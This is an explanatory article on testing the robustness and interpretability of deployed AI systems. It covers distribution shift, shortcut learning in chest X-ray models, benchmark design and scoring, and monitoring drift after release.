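# Robustness and output interpretability as tests of deployed AI systems in changing environments

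## What do robustness and interpretable output mean for an AI system in use?

Developers, regulators and researchers use robustness and output interpretability to judge whether people can rely on a deployed AI system. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance or safe behaviour when inputs or conditions differ, by accident or because someone intended it, from those its developers built it on. Output interpretability is how far a person can tell why a system gave a particular output. A European report of 2020 paired robustness with explainability. The pairing is useful in practice because a system can give right answers for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, and someone who can see those reasons has a chance of noticing before the answers go wrong. Both properties matter for systems that predict a single label or number, such as programs that read X-rays or score loan applicants.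 They matter equally for language models, which write text, and for agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps.

### Training data, test data and benchmarks

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Developers collect training data, which are inputs paired with the right answers, such as X-rays with their diagnoses, and adjust a model until its outputs match those answers. Because a model could memorise these examples, developers hold others back as test data and score the finished model on them. A benchmark combines a fixed test set with a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score, so different teams can compare models on the same terms.

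Test data usually comes from shuffling one collection and splitting it at random. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states that this assumes both parts come from the same distribution, meaning one source with the same mix of cases. Such a test catches memorisation, because a model that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones, but it cannot catch a fault that both parts share. If every photograph of a ferry in the collection also shows water, so do the ferry photographs in the test set, and a model that responds only to water can still get a perfect score.

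Water is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a sound basis for it and may stop working elsewhere. Ordinary training does not discourage shortcuts. As Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, training rewards whatever reduces the model's error, so two features that reduce it equally well are equally good choices. A model that does well on a benchmark may therefore still be relying on shortcuts.

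### Three kinds of distribution shift

A shortcut causes errors when the data change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after release. Test data are in-distribution, or familiar, if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution, or shifted, if that source has changed.

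The mathematics is short. Let x stand for an input and y for its right answer. The data distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting the two together, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common each input is, and P(y|x) describes how probable each answer is given that input. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical systems degrade after release, sorts the possible changes into three kinds.

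Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while P(y|x) stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. If most of the training recordings came from adults but most users are teenagers, the model will receive coughs that sound unlike those in its training data. This is purely covariate shift as long as a given sound is as likely to indicate the disease in teenagers as in adults.

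Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for a given answer, P(x|y), stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) notes that the label shift assumption suits medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. Flu symptoms, for example, are much the same in January and July, but far fewer patients have flu in July. Suppose 80% of patients with flu run a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 30% of a clinic's patients have flu in January, the probability that a feverish patient has it is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 77%. If 2% have flu in July, the same calculation gives about 14%. A model trained on January's patients would therefore raise many false alarms in July.

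Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, P(y|x). That probability also changed in the flu example, but only because flu became rarer; in concept shift, the relation itself changes. Suppose a medical body lowers the blood-pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension. Patients with readings between the old and new thresholds now have hypertension, though their readings haven't changed, and a model trained on the old rule will misclassify them. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift. It is also hard to detect from the inputs, which may look the same as before.

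Real changes rarely fit a single category. A new scanner can alter how the same tumour looks, which changes P(x|y) but not how common tumours are. The formula is too narrow for agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an agent's tools, permissions and feedback can change, as can the other actors around it, and that an agent's own behaviour can alter the situations it later encounters.

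### Robustness to accident and to attack

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, defines robustness as stable performance under perturbations, distribution shifts and adversarial interference, and distinguishes it from safety, which means not causing harm. According to the survey, robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient; a robust system can still give dangerous advice consistently.

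The definition covers both accidental changes and deliberate attacks, which call for different tests. Accidental changes, such as fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar accent, are not aimed at a system's weak points, so a tester can sample such conditions and report an average. An attacker searches for the weak points. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot can reword the request a hundred times and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the hundred would succeed about 63% of the time, even though the chatbot would refuse 99% of such requests.

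In either situation, robustness is always relative to particular changes. Nobody can test a system against every possible change, and a change in the data does not necessarily mean that the system will fail. Much depends on which features changed and whether the system relied on them.

### Three sources of evidence about an output

The explanation a user sees for a system's output usually comes from a separate method that a developer runs on the model. One common method, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. For an image, the result is a heat map laid over the picture. A language model can also write out its own reasoning, which is called a chain of thought when it comes before the answer. This text reads as an explanation, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and it may not match what produced the answer.

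Researchers can also study the model's internal computation. They record the numbers that pass between its layers and check what information those numbers carry, often by training a small classifier called a probe. The numbers can carry information that the model does not use. An outsider can see that a résumé mentions gender, as Fel and colleagues observe, but the model's computation determines whether its screening score depends on gender.

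The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a research contest, combines robustness and interpretability. Entrants must determine which model answers a given problem correctly and robustly. The organisers decide in advance which changes the models should be robust to, because they consider it intractable to determine robustness to all possible changes.

### The chest-tube case

A much-studied fault in medical AI shows how robustness and interpretability are connected. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has entered the space between the lung and the chest wall. According to Forrester's *Simple Pneumothorax*, doctors diagnose the condition with a chest X-ray and usually treat it by inserting a tube. Because doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, an X-ray that shows one generally belongs to a patient whose collapsed lung they already know about.

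*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the cases of collapsed lung that the model had missed and noticed that many had no chest tube. The radiologist then labelled the test images for tubes, and the team scored the model separately on images with and without them. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

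The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for images with a tube and 0.77 for those without. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with tubes and 60% in the group without. Tubes appeared in 80% of the test set's collapsed-lung images, so reporting a collapsed lung whenever a tube was present would have found that same share of cases. The 80% figure is open to doubt, because Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used other annotators' labels for a sample of the same collection and found tubes in 49.5% of men's collapsed-lung images and 42.8% of women's.

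The fault is first a failure of robustness. When the model moves from a hospital archive to an emergency department, nobody has yet treated the patients it is supposed to find, so they have no tubes. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, reproduced the problem by training a standard network on images in which three quarters of the collapsed lungs came with a tube. The network scored an AUC of 0.995 on a test set where tube and disease occurred together, but only 0.23 on one where they occurred separately. That is far below the 0.5 expected from chance, because the network mostly ranked patients who had a tube and no collapse above patients who had a collapse and no tube. The test sets were small, at 100 images in total, but their size can't explain such a large effect. The same design works for shortcuts in text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation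 for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses test sets that preserve, remove or reverse the link between a person's gender and occupation in short biographies.

Newer models can still be better at detecting collapsed lungs when a chest tube is present. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found this pattern in five of six models trained on images and text together. The sixth had performed no better than chance at finding collapsed lungs in a separate test, so its result is little reassurance. But the fault is avoidable. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, compared algorithms on 3,062 X-rays from one hospital. For collapses on one side, an algorithm trained with the collapsed area outlined on only some images scored 0.767 with tubes and 0.601 without. A successor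 trained with outlines on every positive image scored 0.892 and 0.831. The successor also learned from additional hospitals' images, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, found that a commercial system performed no worse without a tube than overall. Its developers had trained it to report 124 separate findings, including chest tubes. However, the lead author worked for the vendor, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

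An explanation can reveal the same fault without a new test set. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) produced heat maps by two methods, and on some images both highlighted a chest tube instead of the collapsed lung. Evidence from inside a model is less clear so far. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to successive stages of a medical image model. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the later probes gave more confident predictions when a tube was present, which the team interprets as a sign of the shortcut. But the final AUC differed little, at 0.840 with tubes and 0.812 without. The team also checked five images by eye and found that three showed a tube the labels had missed.

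An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the model performed worst on the patients who most needed it. A fairness audit could easily miss them. Such audits usually compare groups by recorded attributes such as age and sex, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that they miss groups that the records do not identify. The tube can also create a gap between recorded groups. On a second public collection, Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between men and women, which lost significance once they gave both sexes the same share of tubes. They conclude that the shortcut caused much of a gap that earlier researchers had tried to explain by anatomy, though they did not rule out differences in the patients' other illnesses.

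### What the tests have to establish

A test of robustness or interpretability may fail to measure the harms that people fear from distribution shift, misuse and bias. An AUC of 0.87 correctly measured how well the model ranked images from an archive, but it was a poor guide to the danger for an untreated patient. Researchers discuss this gap as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. The problem persists in newer models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good average accuracy hides a collapse in performance on particular findings.

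The other question is whether a system that scores well before release still does so afterwards. Kina and Petersen raised their network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images that had either the tube or the disease but not both. They adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without a tube, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The adjustment works only if someone has already identified the tube as the shortcut and the hospital can tell the system whether each new patient has one.

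## How is performance under changed conditions tested before release?

Testers need data that differ from the training data in a known way to measure how a model performs under changed conditions before release. They can alter existing test data, collect new data, or split a dataset so that some hospitals, places or years appear only in the test set. A model that scores well on one of these tests may score poorly on another.

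### Corrupted images

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and for years it was the standard benchmark for image recognition. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images, including camera noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They asked developers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles damage it was not trained on. Earlier researchers had found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds.

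Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides the object, while a change in brightness rarely does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. For each kind of corruption:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, which is 100% for AlexNet by definition. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, scored 76.7%. It also made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lower score doesn't by itself show that it is more robust. A second measure subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing, so it compares only the errors that the damage added.

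The two measures can disagree. Suppose AlexNet gets 80% of foggy images wrong on average and a newer network gets 62% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or about 78%. But if their clean error rates are those just given, fog added 36.5 points to AlexNet's error rate and 38.1 points to the newer network's, so the newer network's relative corruption error is about 104%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in their tests, where networks from AlexNet to ResNet made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

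The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which tests stability. It turns a photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, each slightly shifted, tilted or brightened, and counts how often the network's answer changes across the sequence. The count doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a network that gives the same wrong answer for every frame gets a perfect score.

Simulated damage is easy to produce, repeat and grade by severity, but real changes may be of a different kind. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones.

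### A new test set from the old recipe

A milder test uses new data collected without deliberately changing the conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and had paid online workers check the labels under the original instructions. If the procedure had fully determined the data, models should have scored about the same on both sets.

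Every model did worse, and most lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that scored best on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2% accuracy. When an answer counted as correct if it was among a model's first five guesses, the best model's loss equaled about five years of progress in the field.

The team considered three causes, which they set out as a sum. Let L be a model's error rate, S and S′ the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the wider pools of images from which each set came. Then:

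L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The last bracket is the effect of chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, this is about one percentage point either way, far too little to explain the drop. The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had tuned models against for almost a decade. If later models had fitted the peculiarities of those images, they should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, but they lost slightly less, and the order of the models hardly changed.

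The remaining explanation is the middle bracket, a difference between the two pools. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Choosing which photographs to keep during data cleaning was therefore enough to change the scores by more than ten points.

### Other hospitals, other places, other years

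Real-world distribution shift usually has a source that testers can name, such as a new hospital or a later year. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with such shifts, including shifts between hospitals, between wildlife cameras, and across time and place in satellite images.

In one of them, Camelyon17, a model must find tumour tissue in small patches of microscope slides. It trains on slides from three hospitals and is tested on slides from another, which prepares and scans its slides somewhat differently. Networks with ordinary training scored about 93% on slides from the familiar hospitals and about 70% on those from the new one. In another dataset, iWildCam, a model must identify the species in photographs from automatic cameras. The score fell from about 47 to 31 out of 100 when the photographs came from new cameras, on a measure that gives rare species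 as much weight as common ones.

To close such gaps, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training a model on several sources of data, or domains, so that it also works on one it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared these methods on equal terms. Their benchmark, DomainBed, combines seven image datasets. In one, PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The tester hides one domain, trains the model on the rest, scores it on the hidden one, and repeats this for each domain.

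In a comparison of 45,900 trained networks, no method clearly beat ordinary training, which minimises the average error across all the training domains. On PACS, careful ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best published result from a special method. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects, the figures were 67.5% and 65.5%. Larger networks and standard image alterations during training, such as random cropping, helped ordinary training reach this level.

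Some earlier comparisons may also have been unfair because researchers chose a method's settings by looking at results on the hidden domain, which a developer would not have before release. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that DomainBed can have the same problem, since researchers may have used knowledge of the hidden domain to pick the range of settings to search.

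Image models today are usually pretrained on enormous web collections, so data meant to test them under changed conditions may already be familiar. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) splits DomainBed's test images by how well the pretrained model already matched each image to the name of its class. On the well-matched images, existing methods sometimes beat a model trained on the hidden domain. The paper identifies a need for further work on the poorly matched images. A high DomainBed score may therefore be a poor guide to performance on images unlike anything in the pretraining data.

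The comparison with ordinary training still holds in 2026 for models that combine video, sound and other signals. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare eight specialized methods with ordinary training. They also trained a reference model directly on the target domain to show what was achievable. The table gives mean accuracy for three of their tasks.

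| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Diagnosing faults in motors (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Judging sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That is fair for actions and sentiment but understates the result for motors, where the best method gained more than eight points. No method was reliably best, and one that led on several kitchen-video tests came last on motors. In every row, most of the gap to the reference model remains.

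### Reworded and renumbered problems

Testers often cannot tell which questions resemble a language model's training text, because that text covers much of the public web and may include the test questions with their answers. One remedy is to generate new versions of known questions.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on altered arithmetic problems. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Every version of a problem requires the same reasoning, so a model that has learned the method should do equally well on all of them. Most of the models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The strongest models' scores barely changed.

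A harder variant added a sentence that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the answer. One problem about picking kiwis mentions that five were smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five. Such sentences cut accuracy by up to 65%. Changing the numbers in a problem mainly exposes memorised answers, while adding an irrelevant sentence tests whether a model can ignore the kind of detail that school problems normally include for a reason.

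These scores describe models from 2024 and before. School arithmetic no longer separates the leading models, and testers now study the effects of changed conditions on much harder tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this for CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. Agents had come close to the maximum score, but it was unclear whether they had learned the task or whether developers had adapted them to the benchmark. Developers can adjust an agent's instructions, tools or time limits until it passes a fixed set of tasks. The earlier tasks all came from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, so the new suite, CORE-Bench OOD, has 19 tasks from other fields.

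### Three ways to score the result

Whatever the design, a tester ends up with two numbers for each model, its accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on shifted data. The simplest score is the second number alone. Another is the drop from the first to the second. Taori and colleagues proposed a third, effective robustness, which compares a model with what its familiar accuracy would lead one to expect. The tester plots many existing models, fits a line that predicts shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy, and subtracts:

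effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted by the line

Suppose earlier models follow the line "shifted = 1.2 × familiar − 30", in percentage points, and a developer is comparing two new models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | **75%** | 70% |
| Drop | 15 points | **10 points** |
| Shifted accuracy the line predicts | 78% | 66% |
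| Effective robustness | −3 points | **+4 points** |

A is better on shifted accuracy, and B is better on the other two measures. A hospital choosing between them for these shifted conditions should pick A, because it will make fewer mistakes. A researcher looking for training methods that make models robust should study B, because it does better under shifted conditions than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. If B's training method also works on a model as accurate as A, the resulting model could outperform both.

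The drop is the easiest of the three to misread. A model that guesses at random on both test sets has no drop. Even among good models, the drop partly reflects ordinary accuracy. On the line above, a typical model with 90% familiar accuracy loses 12 points and one with 80% loses 14, so a developer could shrink the drop just by raising familiar accuracy. Effective robustness corrects for this, but it depends on which models the tester used to fit the line. A positive value also doesn't guarantee safety, because a model can exceed a very low predicted accuracy and still be useless.

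Most models had little effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues fitted the line "new = 1.11 × original − 20.2" to the models' accuracy on the new and original test sets. The line predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%, and 62.2% for VGG-19, an older network, which scored 61.9%. Both models lost more than 11 points, within 0.3 points of the loss the line predicted.

### Accuracy on the line

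*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that this regularity is common. Accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data across a wide range of models, on variants of ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" and usually fit the line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

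If models that do better on familiar data always did better on shifted data too, testing would be much easier. A developer could improve accuracy on familiar data, expect shifted accuracy to follow, and even predict the shifted score. Many also concluded from this pattern that shortcuts can't be doing much damage.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. On Camelyon17, models with the same accuracy at the familiar hospitals can differ widely in accuracy at the new one. A high correlation can also come from models that have failed. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested them on data from other states. When they converted the records into text and then into numerical codes produced by a language model, many of the resulting models gave the same answer for everybody,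 so their accuracy was just the share of people for whom that answer was right. On a plot, these models cluster away from the working ones, and a line through both groups can fit well without predicting anything useful about the working models.

### Do these benchmarks test for shortcuts?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reject the conclusion that models with higher accuracy on familiar data will also have higher accuracy under changed conditions. They argue that the two rise together on these benchmarks because the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. The data change, but relying on shortcuts still improves accuracy.

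In Colored MNIST, one of DomainBed's datasets, the task is to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Each digit is coloured, and the colour matches the label in 90% of images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. A quarter of the labels are reversed at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time.

A model that uses only colour is more accurate than that model in the first domain, by 90% to 75%. In the second, the link between colour and label is weaker, but the colour model is still ahead by 80% to 75%. A tester who used only the second domain as shifted data would find the colour model more accurate on both familiar and shifted data, and would choose it even though it ignores the digits. In the third domain the link is reversed, and the colour model's accuracy falls to 10%. Trained networks behave similarly. *Target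 Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy in the first two domains and did badly in the third.

The shift must therefore weaken the shortcut so much that a model relying on it does worse than one that doesn't. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. The chest-tube test described earlier, in which tube and disease occurred separately, is an example of such a shift.

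The team then checked existing benchmarks, and most of the leading datasets still showed the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account from the institute that partly funded the work, reports that the image datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS. The team also examined Civil Comments, about two million news-site comments that models must label as toxic or not, and found that shortcuts are a concern in text too.

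Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that DomainBed's domains, except in Colored MNIST, change the images but probably not how they relate to their labels. Similarly, *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the satellite test images in WILDS were taken several years after the training images but do not reverse the shortcuts in the training data.

In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing shortcuts inside the benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each model got right. They then used a search procedure to select the shifted images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar images did worst relative to the others. In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted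 images was 0.89 over all the images from a new camera. On a selected subset of up to 1,000 of those images, about 16%, it was −0.77. The images left out tended to resemble the training data, such as a daylight picture with a bobcat in the centre, while the selected ones included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. Models that were better on average were worse for patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In Civil Comments, the correlation was negative on a subset containing about half of the shifted comments. In PACS, the largest such subset was only 6% of the images, so the problem varies widely between benchmarks.

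Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, to check that the negative correlation was not just a product of searching for one. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the two groups had entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not simply hard ones. It is less certain that shortcuts are always the cause. For several datasets, the researchers could not say what the selected images had in common, and AI models asked to describe the difference gave inconsistent results.

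Researchers also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) represent the view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds across the shifted data as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a biased link, such as one between gender and occupation, can be common enough to appear in both the training data and the test data. A model that uses it will score well on average and still fail the people for whom the link is false. The dispute is partly about purpose, since a benchmark on the line is a reasonable guide to average accuracy under a similar shift but can't rule out a fault like reliance on the chest tube.

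The team also tested newer models that were pretrained on images and text together, without training them further. The correlation on the selected subsets was positive again, between 0.62 and 1.00. The team does not take this as evidence of robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either part of each benchmark, so both parts may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Both may instead have been familiar, if the images were public and had been in the pretraining data. The comparison does not measure a shift in either case.

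### Models that look the same on the ordinary test

Training the same design twice on the same data gives two different models, because training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. To test how much this matters, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one ImageNet network that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines these random choices. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy differed much more on some of the image corruptions in ImageNet-C.

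The same thing happened with copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Their results were similar on the ordinary test but differed on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The team calls this underspecification. Many solutions fit the training data and do equally well on the ordinary test, and the developer gets one of them by chance, but some rely on features that will fail later.

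The Camelyon17 result is another example. The 70% is an average over repeated training runs, which had a standard deviation of about six points at the new hospital. A developer therefore needs to stress-test the exact model that will be deployed, since results for an earlier trained version may not apply to it. A researcher claiming that a training method improves robustness needs to test models from several runs, because a single model may do well due to its random seed rather than the method.

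### Which shifts, and how severe?

Test designers have to start with where the system will be used. A hospital that is about to replace its scanners needs test images from the new scanners, and ImageNet-C's snow images are of little use to it. To test whether a system relies on a shortcut, designers need cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Such cases may be rare in ordinary data, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for unplanned events that broke old patterns, such as a pandemic.

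Testing for one shortcut is rarely enough, because real images contain several at once and reducing a model's reliance on one may increase its reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) notes that Waterbirds, the most widely used dataset of this type, tests only whether a model relies on the background behind a bird. The paper's own dataset, UrbanCars, therefore includes two shortcuts, the background and a second object that tends to appear with the car. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* similarly recommends scoring each model on several hidden domains. Evaluators should then report the results separately, or at least include worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group of cases where the model does worst), because an average can hide a failure in one domain or group.

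The test designer also has to decide how much each level of severity counts. ImageNet-C weights its five levels equally, which makes networks easy to compare but doesn't reflect how often each level occurs in any particular place. A test for a port with light fog most mornings and thick fog twice a year would need different weights. The designer should settle such choices before testing, as in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge.

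The severity of a shift also depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* compares two ways of adding a training domain to Colored MNIST. Adding one in which colour matched the label in most images, as in the existing training domains, left the reversed test domain as hard as before. Adding one in which the colours were already mostly reversed brought accuracy on the same test domain much closer to accuracy on the other domains.

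The severity of the tested change can determine which method looks best. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted shortcuts of different strengths in clinical data and then reversed them in the test. Special training methods beat ordinary training by a significant margin only when the shortcut was extremely strong. At that strength, ordinary training did worse than chance, and the special methods still did far worse than a model that ignored the shortcut would have.

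## Can a fall in performance be noticed after release, without the right answers?

Testers can score a model before release because they have the right answers. After release, its operator may get the right answers late, for only some cases, or never. A bank takes several years to learn whether its borrowers repay, and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have. Meanwhile, conditions keep changing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a clinical model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, because patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and disease rates all change.

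### Hurricanes and sepsis

When an AI model such as Google DeepMind's predicts where a hurricane will be in five days, forecasters can measure its error five days later. They can do this for every storm and compare several models on the same storms, so they can notice within a season that one has become worse. The forecast may lead people to evacuate, but it doesn't change the storm's path.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics. A model that predicts sepsis can change the answer later used to score it. If doctors treat a flagged patient and sepsis never develops, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, though it may have saved the patient. An alert can also prompt doctors to look for sepsis and record a case that they would have missed in a patient without an alert, which makes the model look better than it is.

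Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, supplied one such model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged just 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

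A later study at the same university found a fault much like the reliance on chest tubes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured an AUC of 0.62, which fell to about the level of chance when they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. Epic had revised the model by the time this study was published. Ross (2022), in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, reported that the company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

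Newer tools appear to do better. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter in a handbook on governing medical AI, cites Cleveland Clinic's 2025 results for a different sepsis platform. Over more than 760,000 patient encounters, the platform found 46% more sepsis cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts, and alerted staff 5.7 hours before antibiotic treatment. The chapter attributes these results to careful local testing before release and continued monitoring afterwards. It adds that, more commonly, a vendor's reported accuracy does not hold at the hospital that buys the tool.

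### Comparing new inputs with old ones

An operator who has no answers yet can still watch the inputs. The first step is to choose a reference window, such as the test data or the first three months of use. The operator then divides each input feature into bands, calculates the share of cases in each band, and does the same for a recent window. A statistic summarises how far the two sets of shares differ. One common choice, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI):

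PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of reference cases in band i, cᵢ is the share of current cases in that band, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds to the total whether its share has grown or shrunk. Suppose a hospital's patients have become older:

| Age | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| 40 to 64 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
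| 65 and over | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.241** |

The last step is to set an alarm level. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a major shift. These levels are conventions and aren't based on how much a shift affects accuracy. In this example, the share of older patients has doubled, but the PSI has not passed 0.25. The change is harmless if the model works equally well at every age, but if it works badly for older patients, its errors may have risen sharply.

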